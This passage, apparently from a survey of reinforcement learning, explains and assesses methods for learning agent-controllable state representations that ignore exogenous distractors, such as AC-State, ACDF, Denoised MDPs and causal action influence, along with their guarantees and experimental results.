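The leaves can help a model infer the action if the behaviour policy responds to them. Pathak and colleagues collected data with the policy the agent was learning, whose actions depend on what the agent sees. If an agent in Super Mario Bros. learns to jump whenever an enemy approaches, a model can use the enemy's position to infer the action.

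The agent crossed a significant portion of the game's first level with curiosity as its only reward. In ViZDoom it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. These results show that the bonus is useful, but not what the code contains.

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, trained their code in the same way and used it to count visits. The bonus for a situation is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar codes already stored in that episode, so the bonus for a fifth visit is half that for a second. In their Random Disco Maze, every piece of wall takes one of five colours at random at each step, so ten pieces alone can produce almost 10 million different pictures. An agent that counted pictures instead of codes would keep receiving bonuses for new situations even if it stood still.

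The full agent doubled its base agent's performance on hard exploration Atari games. It was the first to score in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, averaging 8,400 points. These gains cannot all be credited to the code, because the agent had other new parts, including a slower measure of novelty across episodes and a family of policies that explored to different degrees.

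### An inverse model that points

The Attentive Dynamics Model (ADM) also shows which parts of the picture it used to infer the action. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) divide the picture into a 9-by-9 grid. For each cell, a small network scores the possible actions using the cell's features and how they have changed since the previous frame. Another network gives each cell a weight. The weights add up to 1, and most are zero. ADM adds up the weighted scores for each action and converts the totals into probabilities. A cell should therefore receive a large weight only if it helps to identify the action, and the cell with the largest weight serves as an estimate of the agent's location.

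Some actions have no visible effect, for example when the character in Montezuma's Revenge is already mid-jump. Choi and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that spreads the weights more evenly when the action is unpredictable. They also trained each cell to predict the action by itself, so the model could keep learning in places where the weights were still wrong.

In four games, the estimated location was typically one or two grid cells from the true one. Choi and colleagues used this estimate to reward visits to new places. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 13 to 6,635, about the same as the 6,600 they obtained by reading the true location from the game's memory. In Venture, however, the score was 204 with the estimated location and 1,100 with the true one.

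Counting visits by location alone was not enough, because the agent has good reason to revisit places after the character picks up a key. Choi and colleagues therefore counted visits separately for each total of points collected. They also grouped similar-looking scenes to tell rooms apart. The agent caused the key to disappear from the room, but a model that locates the character does not record this change.

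### What one step leaves out

The model leaves out the box in the grid world for the same reason. Corcoll and colleagues argue that the agent's position is enough to identify the action.

Recording the box helps a one-step model infer the action where the box blocks the agent, but not where the agent can move it freely. Suppose the agent chooses its actions at random and remains in the same cell. If the box is to its right and jammed against a wall, the agent may have stayed or tried to go right. If the floor to its right is clear, it cannot have tried to go right.

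A one-step model can also confuse places that are far apart. Suppose nine rooms form a ring, and the agent can move one room forward or back. An encoder could label the rooms 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Every forward move would then go from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 or 3 to 1, and every backward move would be the reverse. The model would infer every action correctly, even though each label would cover three rooms. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with six states.

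### Inferring a whole path

One remedy, used in Efroni and colleagues' Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), is to infer everything the agent has done since the start of the episode. The agent repeatedly follows sequences of actions fixed in advance, and a classifier estimates from the final picture which sequence produced it. On open floor, "up, down" and "stay, stay" end in the same endogenous state, so the classifier should give them equal probabilities whatever the spider is doing. PPE then drops one of the two sequences, extends each remaining sequence by every possible action, and repeats the test. It ends up with one route to each endogenous state at each time step.

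Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed grows with S²A²H, apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of endogenous states, A is the number of actions and H is the length of an episode. The size of the exogenous state does not appear in this expression.

PPE learned to open combination locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. In these locks, one wrong choice among ten actions leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode, and random background bits change at the same time. An otherwise similar agent with a one-step inverse model had not learned to open any of them after 500,000 episodes, and its encoder had difficulty separating two states that required different actions. In a grid world with coloured ellipses drifting over the picture, PPE compared about 200,000 pairs of sequences. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it never merged two sequences that led to different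 states.

PPE requires every episode to begin in nearly the same endogenous state, which doesn't happen when a robot works continuously. It also requires actions to have nearly deterministic effects, and it learns a separate code for each time step.

### AC-State

AC-State, short for Agent Control-Endogenous State, can learn from one long run. It takes a picture at time t and another k steps later, and predicts only the first action on the path between them:

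loss = −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k)

Training draws k at random between 1 and a maximum, K, and gives the model that value as input. Many encoders may reach the lowest possible loss. AC-State selects the one with the fewest distinct codes. That encoder omits the spider's position, because recording it would multiply the number of codes without improving any prediction.

Comparing all possible encoders is impractical, so Lamb and colleagues approximate this rule. They penalise the amount of information that passes through the network, and then replace the network's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes.

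Recording the pushed box helps the model when it must infer an action from a state more than one step later. Suppose the agent stands just to the left of the box on open floor, chooses each of its five actions equally often, and is back in the same cell two steps later. It may have gone right and left, left and right, up and down, or down and up, or it may have stayed twice. Given only the agent's position, each first action has probability 1/5. But if the box has moved, the first action must have been "right", and if it has not, the other four actions are equally likely. Recording the box therefore reduces the average loss from ln 5 (1.61) to 4/5 × ln 4 (1.11).

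The same objective separates the rooms in the ring of nine. Three moves forward from room 1 lead to room 4, and three moves back lead to room 7. Rooms 4 and 7 previously shared the code 1, but the model can now infer the first move only if their codes differ.

Lamb and colleagues argue that the best possible prediction of the first action depends only on the endogenous states at the start and end of the interval, so an encoder gains nothing from the background. They also argue that merging any two endogenous states would make some prediction worse. If both claims hold, the smallest code that predicts as well as possible is guaranteed to be the endogenous state.

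The guarantee assumes unlimited data from a policy that ignores the background and tries every action in every endogenous state. It also assumes that there are finitely many endogenous states, that actions affect them deterministically, and that the agent can reach any of them from any other. The diameter, D, is the largest number of steps in the shortest route between any two of these states.

The grid world itself breaks one of these conditions, because the agent can never get the box out of a corner once it has pushed it there. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude irreversible changes, continuous control and worlds with many separate objects, which have too many combinations.

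### An arm, nine mazes and a house

Lamb and colleagues first tried AC-State on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, with walls between some of them. A television, flashing lights and toy birds were in the background. The arm moved at random for six hours, which yielded 14,000 pictures. A probe then predicted the arm's true position from each method's code. The second error in the table measures how far the transitions implied by the code differ from the true ones.

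| Method | Arm position predicted correctly | Error in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the picture | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predict the next picture | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model ignored the television about as well as AC-State did, but it gave the three positions in the middle row the same code. Lamb and colleagues had shown that, with these walls, a model could merge exactly those three and still infer every action correctly. The experiment is good evidence that this theoretical fault occurs in trained networks.

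The second test used nine mazes with a figure in each, and the agent controlled only one of the figures. Video alone isn't enough to tell which one, but given the recorded actions, AC-State identified the agent's state almost perfectly from 3,000 samples and ignored the other eight mazes.

In a harder version, some actions sent the agent back to the start, so random movement reached no more than a quarter of the maze. Lamb and colleagues had the agent choose a rarely visited code as its goal, take one random action, and then follow a planned route. AC-State learned to predict only the random action. With 25,000 samples, this agent reached all 68 states. Agents that planned with codes from other methods reached 20 to 25, but the comparison did not include a one-step inverse model.

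The maze had 68 states, but the agent needed a list of 80 codes to explore all of it. With 70 codes, it explored 98.5 per cent. The network tends to assign several codes to one state, so a user who set the limit at the true number of states would lose some of them.

The third test took place in a simulator built from images of real houses. The agent moved at random between viewpoints for 20,000 steps while the camera tilted at random to one of three heights. AC-State identified the viewpoint more accurately than models based on reconstruction, prediction or contrastive learning, and its code contained less information about the tilt. However, the "action" the model had to predict was the identity of the next viewpoint, so the labels specified what the encoder was supposed to discover. This makes the result weaker evidence than the robot arm test, where the labels were only directions of movement.

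### Two states that AC-State can merge

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found an error in the second half of the guarantee. AC-State is trained to separate two states only if there is a third state from which the agent can reach either of them in exactly the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues call the smallest such number the witness distance. Paths of that length to the two states must start with different actions, because if they shared a first action, the agent could reach both states from the next state in one step fewer.

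The witness distance can exceed the diameter, although Lamb and colleagues' proof assumes that it cannot. A world with four states provides a counterexample. From state a, the agent can take a long loop through b and then c back to a, or a short loop through d. It has no choice anywhere else. The longest journey, such as the one from b to d, takes three steps, so the diameter D is 3. The table shows where the agent can be after leaving a.

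| Steps since leaving a | If it took the long loop first | If it took the short loop first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | c or a |

For the first three steps, c and d never appear in the same row. Because the model is given k, it can infer the first choice just as well if c and d share a code, so AC-State can merge them when K = 3. After four steps, the agent may be in either state, depending on its first choice. The witness distance is 4, and the training objective favors separating the two states only if K is at least 4.

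Merging c and d does not harm a plan for returning to a, since both lead there in one step. It does matter if the agent later receives a reward for being in d, because the code cannot represent that goal.

Levine and colleagues prove that the witness distance, when it is finite, is at most

2D² + D

For D = 3, the bound is 21. They also construct worlds in which AC-State fails for every K below roughly D²/2, so no rule that grows only in proportion to D would be safe.

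These failures disappear if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put. Suppose that from there it can reach one place in five steps and another in three. If it waits two steps before heading for the nearer one, it can reach either in exactly five. The witness distance then never exceeds the diameter. The robot arm could stay put, which helps to explain why AC-State worked so well on it. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases", but add that an agent cannot stay in place indefinitely in many real environments.

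### Worlds with a fixed rhythm

Sometimes no value of K is large enough. Suppose the long loop has one more state, e, between c and a. The loops now take four and two steps, so the agent can return to a only after an even number of steps. It can be in c only at even times and in d only at odd times. Since the model is given k, it never has to distinguish c from d. Their witness distance is infinite. Levine and colleagues show that this can happen only when the dynamics are periodic in this way.

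This time the merger spoils planning. State c leads to e, but d leads straight back to a, so an agent that gives them the same code cannot predict where it will be next. Levine and colleagues therefore add a forward model that works entirely on codes:

added loss = −log Q(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ)

Q is the probability that the forward model assigns to the next code. If c and d share a code, the forward model cannot determine whether e or a comes next. If they have separate codes, it can predict correctly every time. The forward model would be useless without the inverse model, which prevents the encoder from making the next code perfectly predictable by giving every picture the same code.

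The combined method, ACDF, adds a larger K and a forward model to AC-State. Levine and colleagues prove that any encoder that minimises both losses captures a correct endogenous state if K is at least as large as the largest finite witness distance. The proof still requires deterministic effects, unlimited data and a policy that ignores the background.

Merging states in a periodic world is sometimes correct. In Lamb and colleagues' example of a ring of six states, a one-step model can give opposite states the same code. An agent that moves at every step alternates between odd and even states whatever it does, so the parity of its state behaves like an exogenous clock. The agent controls only which of the three opposite pairs it is in, and three codes are enough to record that. The ring of nine has no such clock, so merging its rooms loses something the agent controls.

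An alternative to the forward model is to withhold the exact value of k. The model would then have to separate more states, but it would also have a reason to record the background. Suppose one action leads from a to c directly and another leads there in two steps, while a background light that the agent doesn't influence switches on or off at every step. If the model is given only that one or two steps have passed, it can use the light to infer the action, because the light will have changed after one step but not after two.

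### How well the repair works

Levine and colleagues used small simulated worlds in which they could try every possible encoder, so any failure came from the objective or from limited data. One world had five endogenous states and a two-state background. In 50 runs, AC-State never found the correct smallest code with K between 1 and 6, but it did in 96 per cent of runs with K = 7 and 3,200 steps of data. ACDF found the code in every run with only 200 steps, even with K = 1.

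In another world, with ten states and no background, AC-State's success depended sharply on K. With 16,000 steps of data, it succeeded in none of the runs at K = 16, in 98 per cent at K = 22 and in only 30 per cent at K = 30. Choosing a very large K for safety therefore means the model needs more data, because the first action has less influence on more distant pictures and is harder to detect. With the same 16,000 steps, ACDF succeeded in every run for every K from 14 to 30.

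Levine and colleagues then trained neural networks on two sets of nine mazes. They counted a run as a success if, in at least 98 per cent of trials, the agent reached a random goal by using its code to plan a route and following it without new observations. In Lamb and colleagues' original mazes, both methods succeeded in all 20 runs. In mazes with periodic dynamics, AC-State succeeded in one of 20 runs and ACDF in 19.

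The difference is large, but the theory does not fully explain it. The largest finite witness distance in the periodic mazes is 10, so the guarantee requires K = 10. ACDF failed in every run with K = 10 and with K = 5. Its 19 successes came with K = 1, where it consists of a one-step inverse model plus a forward model on the codes. Pathak and colleagues trained a similar pair of models together in 2017, but with continuous features instead of a limited list of codes. In these mazes, then, the gain came from the forward model, and looking many steps ahead made training harder.

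The comparison between the methods is fair because both used the network design that Lamb and colleagues had released. However, Levine and colleagues observe that this design seems particularly well suited to filtering out extra mazes and may not work as well elsewhere, so both methods may find it harder to ignore the background in other pictures.

### Continuous states and hidden ones

A finite list of codes suits nine arm positions, but not the angles of a freely moving arm. ACRO, the method that coped best with the moving diamonds, keeps the multi-step prediction and makes the code a continuous vector. In outline, it adjusts the encoder to maximise

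log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ))

averaged over many pairs of observations from a log. Levine and colleagues describe this work, which Islam and colleagues published in 2023, as an empirical technique. AC-State's guarantee depends on counting codes, and one cannot count the values of a continuous vector, so ACRO's success with the diamonds rests on experiment. For continuous states, Mhammedi and colleagues had proved guarantees in 2020 for the special case in which the endogenous state changes linearly.

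In 2023, Koul and colleagues also used continuous codes and added a forward model, but only for planning. The forward model's errors did not change the encoder, so it could not correct a bad merger as ACDF's does. In the same year, Mhammedi and colleagues extended multi-step inverse models to actions with random effects, although their method, like PPE, treats each time step separately.

All these methods also need the current image to reveal the state. A single image does not show how fast a ball is moving, and a robot in one room cannot see whether it left a door open in another. In 2023, Wu and colleagues adapted AC-State to environments where a limited stretch of the past supplies the information missing from the current image. Levine and colleagues expect the same adaptation to work for ACDF.

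## Dividing a learned state into controllable and uncontrollable parts

An encoder trained to infer actions does not need to represent things the agent does not affect, but the agent may need information about some of them. A driver, for example, does not control other cars but has to avoid them. Some methods therefore keep both kinds of information, in separate parts of the latent representation. Each part has its own forward model, and only the model for the controllable part receives the action. CEN has two similar branches, but it divides a predicted change rather than the state.

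### Two predictors and an adversary

In *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022) train an encoder that turns each picture into a controllable part, zᶜ, and an uncontrollable part, zᵘ. If the spider in the grid world moves round the edge of the glass at one cell per tick, zᶜ would ideally hold the positions of the agent and the box, and zᵘ the position of the spider.

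The action-conditioned predictor estimates how zᶜ will change:

predicted next zᶜ = zᶜ + T_c(zᶜ, zᵘ, a)

The predictor also receives zᵘ because something the agent can't change may determine what an action does. In a maze, the action "right" has no effect if there is a wall to the right. The prediction error trains the encoder, but Kooi and colleagues stop it from adjusting the encoder through the zᵘ input. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the error by moving information about the agent into zᵘ.

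The state-only predictor receives neither the action nor zᶜ:

predicted next zᵘ = zᵘ + T_u(zᵘ)

If the agent acts at random, this predictor cannot predict where the agent will go, so recording the agent's position in zᵘ raises the error. Recording the spider's position does not, because the spider moves predictably. The random policy is necessary because an agent that always walked in a circle would be as predictable as the spider, and this loss would not keep its position out of zᵘ.

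As in ACDF, something must stop the encoder from giving every picture the same code. Here a contrastive loss does so by penalising codes that are close together:

contrastive loss = exp(−C × distance between the codes of two randomly paired pictures)

With C = 5, two codes 0.1 apart incur a loss of 0.61, and two codes 1 apart incur only 0.007.

These three losses still allow the spider into zᶜ, because T_c can predict its movement just as well as T_u can. Kooi and colleagues therefore add an adversary, a network that tries to work out zᵘ from zᶜ. The adversary learns to reduce its error while the encoder learns to increase it:

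encoder's loss = error of T_c + error of T_u + contrastive loss − error of the adversary

If zᶜ contains the spider's position, the adversary succeeds, so training pushes the encoder to remove that position from zᶜ. The separation cannot always be complete. In a maze, the agent's position implies that there is no wall in that cell, so even an ideal zᶜ contains some information about zᵘ.

### Mazes and a falling ball

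Kooi and colleagues trained the encoder on random movements in three simple worlds. In the first, which had four mazes, two numbers came to track the agent's position and a third identified the maze. In the second, the agent moves a paddle while a ball falls. The paddle's position needs only one number, but they gave zᶜ two, to see whether the spare one would encode information about the ball. It encoded some when they trained without the adversary, but with the adversary the ball's effect on zᶜ was negligible. The third world generated its mazes at random from more than 25 million possibilities. There zᶜ again tracked the agent, and zᵘ looked like a map of the walls.

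They then froze the encoder and had an agent learn to fetch a key in the random mazes. It did about as well as an agent that trained its whole network on the reward, and better when it planned three moves ahead. The planner predicted only zᶜ and kept zᵘ fixed, which works because the designers knew that walls do not move. When an inverse model replaced T_c, the code was less orderly and the agent did poorly. Kooi and colleagues suggest this is partly due to cells with only one exit, where an inverse model can't tell which blocked action was taken, but a forward model can still predict the result of each action.

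The evidence for the separation is mostly visual. Kooi and colleagues chose the training settings by inspecting plots of the codes, and set the size of each part using what they knew about each world. They did not measure how much information each part contains about the other.

The walls, like the slope under RunBot, are uncontrollable but still endogenous, so an agent that discarded zᵘ would walk into them.

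### Whether the background may affect the agent

In an Ex-BMDP the two parts of the state move independently, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses the same structure. A looser, one-way form lets the background affect the controllable part, but not the reverse, so the next s depends on ξ as well:

T(s′ | s, ξ, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

A traffic light that only influences a driver's decisions fits the independent form. If the light also operates a barrier, it determines whether accelerating moves the car forward, so the model needs the one-way form. One could instead include the light in s, but then there are more states of s to learn about.

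*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the term "partially controllable Markov decision process" for a process with the one-way form. One of its examples is a taxi on a five-by-five grid where traffic blocks three junctions at random. The traffic can stop the taxi but is not affected by it.

Some methods assume that the agent already knows how the controllable part works and only has to learn about the background. This suits a small investor, who knows how a purchase changes cash and holdings but not where the price will go. Such an agent does not need to explore, because it sees the same prices whatever it does. It can also reuse each observation. If the price rose from 10 to 11, the agent can calculate what it would have gained with any holding and any trade. It can therefore construct counterfactual pairs from an ordinary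 log.

The saving shows up in the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while it is still learning. Let Sᵘ and Sᶜ be the numbers of uncontrollable and controllable states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading terms of the bounds are

standard algorithm: H²√(Sᵘ · Sᶜ · A · K)

with the controllable part known: H²√(Sᵘ · K)

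The taxi has 500 controllable states (25 cells × 5 passenger locations × 4 destinations) and six actions, so the bound shrinks by a factor of √3,000, or about 55. Maran and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with √(Sᵘ · K).

In the taxi test, Maran and colleagues' algorithm learned the best policy within the first few episodes, while a standard one needed thousands to do comparably well. In a share-selling task with 1,000 possible prices, another version learned within 10 to 100 episodes. But they gave their algorithms the rules for how the taxi or the shareholding responds to actions, which the standard algorithms had to learn. The results therefore show the benefit of knowing the division in advance, but they don't show how to find it.

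Even a division that looks obvious may be approximate. Maran and colleagues treat the net inflow to a reservoir as uncontrollable, although it includes evaporation. But a manager who releases water can change the reservoir's surface area, and therefore how much water evaporates, unless the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical.

### Rewards the agent cannot affect

The background can also affect the reward without affecting what the agent's actions do. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) identifies conditions under which such a problem can be split into a process containing the exogenous state and the reward that depends only on it, and a decision process with only the endogenous reward. The agent can then learn from the decision process alone.

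Removing the exogenous reward speeds up learning if it removes noise. If N is the endogenous reward and X the exogenous reward, then

Var(N + X) = Var(N) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(N, X)

so leaving out X helps when Var(X) + 2 Cov(N, X) is positive. Suppose an ice-cream seller's takings vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons connected with the choice of flavours, and the weather independently adds variation with a standard deviation of 10. The total variance is 101 instead of 1, so the seller needs about 101 times as many days to judge a choice equally well. But if both standard deviations were 1 and the correlation were −0.8, the total variance would be only 0.4, and leaving out X would make the estimates noisier. Dietterich and colleagues derive a condition of this kind, and their two algorithms for discovering exogenous variables significantly sped up learning in several test problems.

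Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, classify information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and affects the reward. A bird that the curtain scares away is controllable but doesn't affect the reward, the weather affects the reward but is uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant to the reward. Opening the curtain is the best action whatever the other three do, so a model for this task needs to represent only the curtain.

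Their model therefore has a part x that the agent needs, a part y that evolves by itself, and a part z that may depend on everything but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. The parts x and y change independently, and the reward is the sum of a term for x and a term for y. The weather would not belong in y if its effect on the reward depended on the curtain. The penalty for running a red light depends on both the light and the car, so the light would have to be included in x.

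### More than one valid division

The same data may fit more than one way of dividing the state. Wang and colleagues point out that x, the controllable part, could contain the whole state, since a predictor that receives the action can also predict the parts that the action doesn't affect.

Two divisions of the same size can also fit equally well. Suppose an agent can toggle a lamp, while a warning light switches itself on or off at every tick. The obvious controllable variable is whether the lamp is on, but it could also be whether the lamp and the warning light are in the same state.

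| Action | Lamp | Warning light | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | stays the same | changes | answer changes |
| Toggle the lamp | changes | changes | answer stays the same |

The next answer depends only on the current answer and the action, and the warning light still changes on its own. Both divisions therefore have the independent form, with two states in each part. But when the agent does nothing, the controllable part stays the same in one division and changes at every step in the other.

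This ambiguity would disappear if the warning light changed at random, because one random event would then change both the light and the match. A reward can also remove the ambiguity, for example if the agent earns 1 whenever the lamp is on. The match alone does not determine that reward, and the reward cannot be split into a term for the match plus a term for the warning light.

Wang and colleagues choose the division in which x contains the least information about the observations. Their loss penalizes each part for information that its own predictor failed to predict, and the penalty is larger for x than for the other parts. A flickering light is unpredictable in either part, so recording it in y gives a lower loss. The agent's random moves are predictable in x, whose predictor receives the action, but would add a large penalty in y. The loss favors one part much less strongly for the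 orderly spider, because once its starting position is known, it adds almost no penalty in either part.

They tested a simpler version, with only x and y, on a simulated robot desk with a shaky camera, flickering lights and a television playing videos. A button turns the television's picture greener, and the reward depends on how green it is. The model put the robot arm, the button and the greenness in x, and the videos, camera shake and flicker in y.

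They also tested it on three movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies. The table shows average scores over five runs. Dreamer learns a world model with an undivided code and trains its policy on futures the model generates. CURL learns its code by matching differently cropped copies of the same picture.

| Distractor | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
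| None | 801 | 849 | 417 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 478 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 354 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 390 |

The division greatly improved scores when there were distractors, but it didn't help without them. CURL did better than Denoised MDP with the shaking camera, probably because random cropping teaches a network to ignore small shifts of the picture. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 118 for Denoised MDP on the video background. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later described the method as having higher variance and moderate performance with distractors. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, extended the approach, aiming for a version in which the data determine the parts.

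### Looking ahead at what other cars will do

*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also extends Dreamer with a controllable branch that receives the action and an uncontrollable branch that does not. To keep the agent's effects in the controllable branch, it trains that branch so that the action can be inferred from its states, as in an inverse model. A third branch stores static scenery. The model generates an image from each branch and combines the images with masks.

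Denoised MDPs discard the uncontrollable part, but Iso-Dream can use it. Iso-Dream's policy ignores the background when it is only a distraction. For driving, the model first predicts the uncontrollable part several steps ahead, which doesn't require the agent's future actions as input. The policy then combines these predictions with the current controllable state, so the car can respond to where other cars are going.

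With video backgrounds, Iso-Dream scored 911 at making a simulated figure walk, while DreamerV2, the later version of Dreamer that it builds on, scored 655. At making a simulated cheetah run, the scores were 659 and 475. Iso-Dream was also well ahead in a driving simulator. Its driving performance fell when Pan and colleagues removed the inverse model or gave the policy only the present uncontrollable state. Removing the branch for scenery reduced performance by about 15 per cent. Each driving result comes from three training runs.

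The driving test does not fit the model's assumptions well. When the car moves, its camera moves too, so the agent's actions can change every pixel, including those that show other cars. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the other cars' visible movement as a mixture of the controllable and uncontrollable parts. In the transition formula, the two parts also change independently, so an imagined collision with another car cannot stop the agent's car, although the predicted reward can depend on both parts. Pan and colleagues could not use one design for every test, and concluded that the network's structure should depend on prior knowledge of the environment.

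### Things the agent can change separately

The controllable part of a learned state may still mix together everything the agent affects. In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) also try to separate the contents of this part. They look for pairs of a feature and a policy in which the policy changes that feature and little else. For example, the feature could be a room's lighting, and the policy could be using the light switch.

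Their agent draws a factor φ, which represents an intended change, and follows a policy for producing it. If h and h′ are the codes before and after, the agent's reward is the selectivity:

S(h, φ) = average of log [A(h′, h, φ) / average over other possible factors φ′ of A(h′, h, φ′)]

A measures how well a factor matches the change. Suppose there are four equally likely factors and the average includes the chosen one. If the change matches only the chosen factor, so that A is 1 for that factor and 0 for the rest, the selectivity is ln(1/¼) = 1.39. If it matches the chosen factor and one other equally well, the selectivity is ln 2 = 0.69, and if it matches all four equally well, the selectivity is zero. So the agent earns most from changes that make it clear which factor it chose.

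In a small maze, the method found four factors, one for each direction of movement. The agent's horizontal and vertical positions appeared as perpendicular directions in the code. The method assigned two duplicate "up" actions to the same factor. In another test, eight actions moved two handwritten digits around a grid, and the learned features were almost linearly related to the digits' four coordinates.

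Thomas and colleagues also gave the agent in the maze an action that moved it down and left at once. The method learned no significant separate factor for this action, because "down" and "left" already accounted for it. This was harmless because the agent could also move in each direction separately. If its only actions were down-left and up-right, it could never change one coordinate without the other, and the method would have no basis for separating them.

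In the grid world, no single action moves the box without moving the agent. A longer policy can change only the box's position by having the agent push the box to the right and then step back to the left. Thomas and colleagues tried three-step policies, but the network that proposed factors kept producing only some of the possible ones. They describe their algorithm as unstable and suggest that it may demand too strict a separation.

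### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) looks for sparse effects, where an action changes only a few variables and the rest evolve as they would have without it. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) illustrates this with a desk lamp whose power and colour have separate switches but also occasionally change by themselves.

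Suppose the power changes with probability 0.95 when the agent presses its switch and 0.05 when it does nothing, and the colour changes with probability 0.1 in either case. If both change after a press, one can compare how likely that was with and without the action:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1) = 19

If only the power changes, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9), which is also 19. The colour cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the property that the switch affects. Like Wilkins and Stathis, ACF uses the null action as its baseline, but it compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of subtracting their averages.

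The method trains a classifier for each action to recognise the transitions that action caused. Each classifier's score is a sum with one term per latent variable, which encourages different classifiers to rely on different variables. Two further losses make the latent variables retain the information needed to predict the next state and infer the action. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the latent variables recover the true controllable variables, apart from their order and scale of measurement, if every variable responds to some action and the learned effect of each action involves at most one latent variable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that training encourages this sparsity.

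They tested ACF on pictures of four small worlds. The scores measure how well each latent variable predicts the true variable matched to it, and 1 is the best score. GCL is a more general contrastive method, and DMS assumes that each action always affects the same few variables. The last row shows ACF's largest score between variables that should not correspond, which ought to be zero.

| | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
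|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| ACF, largest mismatch | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.348 | 0.709 |

ACF's clearest advantage is in FourRooms, where the variable that "forward" changes depends on which way the agent is facing. It does less well in Taxi, where the passenger moves only with the taxi, so ACF also has trouble with actions that move many things. It separates the variables poorly in DoorKey, partly because the agent cannot control where the door is, and ACF cannot isolate such a variable.

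An ablation in DoorKey casts doubt on how much the method depends on its comparison with doing nothing. Removing the comparison lowered the matching score only from 0.57 to 0.51, with overlapping confidence intervals, whereas removing the loss for predicting the next state lowered it to 0.20. The comparison may matter more in other worlds, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues ran this test only in DoorKey. They also note that ACF needs an action's effect to be visible immediately.

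### Processes that continue by themselves

When a robot switches on a kettle, the water takes time to boil, and the robot can chop vegetables in the meantime. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) represent such processes explicitly in *ExoPredicator*. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay before the effect. Like Maran and colleagues, they assume that the agent already knows what its own actions do and must learn how the rest of the world works.

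Liang and colleagues call boiling exogenous because it needs no further action, though they note that the robot can start it. They separate what the robot does directly from what happens without its help. In an Ex-BMDP, the water's temperature is endogenous because the robot can influence it.

To learn a process, the system groups the occasions on which the same facts, such as "the jug is full", changed. A language model proposes conditions that might explain each group, and the system selects among them using a statistical score that is higher for simple explanations that fit the recorded timing. A planner can then choose to wait until something changes.

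Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five simulated worlds. In each, the agent saw one or two demonstrations and then practised. On 50 new tasks per world, it solved nearly all those that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball with fans, and over 80 per cent of those that involved boiling water or growing plants. A reinforcement learning agent solved far fewer, even with 1,000 times as much practice. Timing was essential in some worlds, where a planner with hand-written processes scored close to zero when every process had the same delay.

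Some of the failures with boiling water occurred because the system had learned that water spills when the tap is running with nothing underneath, but not that it also spills when the jug under the tap is full.

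## Measuring when and how strongly an agent can influence something

Dividing a state into controllable and uncontrollable parts shows what an agent can ever affect, but not when it can do so. For a robot arm, a cube on a table is in the controllable part even when the gripper is half a metre away and can't reach it in the next time step. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated arm moving at random could affect an object in only 3.3 per cent of steps. A robot that recognised those steps could focus on them when learning to handle the object.

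### Causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues score each object j in each situation s with

C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s)

S′_j is the object's next state and A is the action. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action improves a prediction of S′_j. It can also be written as

C_j(s) = average over actions a of D(P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a prediction that uses the action and one that does not. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the first prediction to its probability under the second, averaged over outcomes weighted by their probability under the first.

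Suppose a gripper has four actions (forward, back, up and stay) and takes each equally often. A forward model predicts the cube's next position with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. When the cube is out of reach, the prediction is the same for every action, so every divergence is zero and C = 0.

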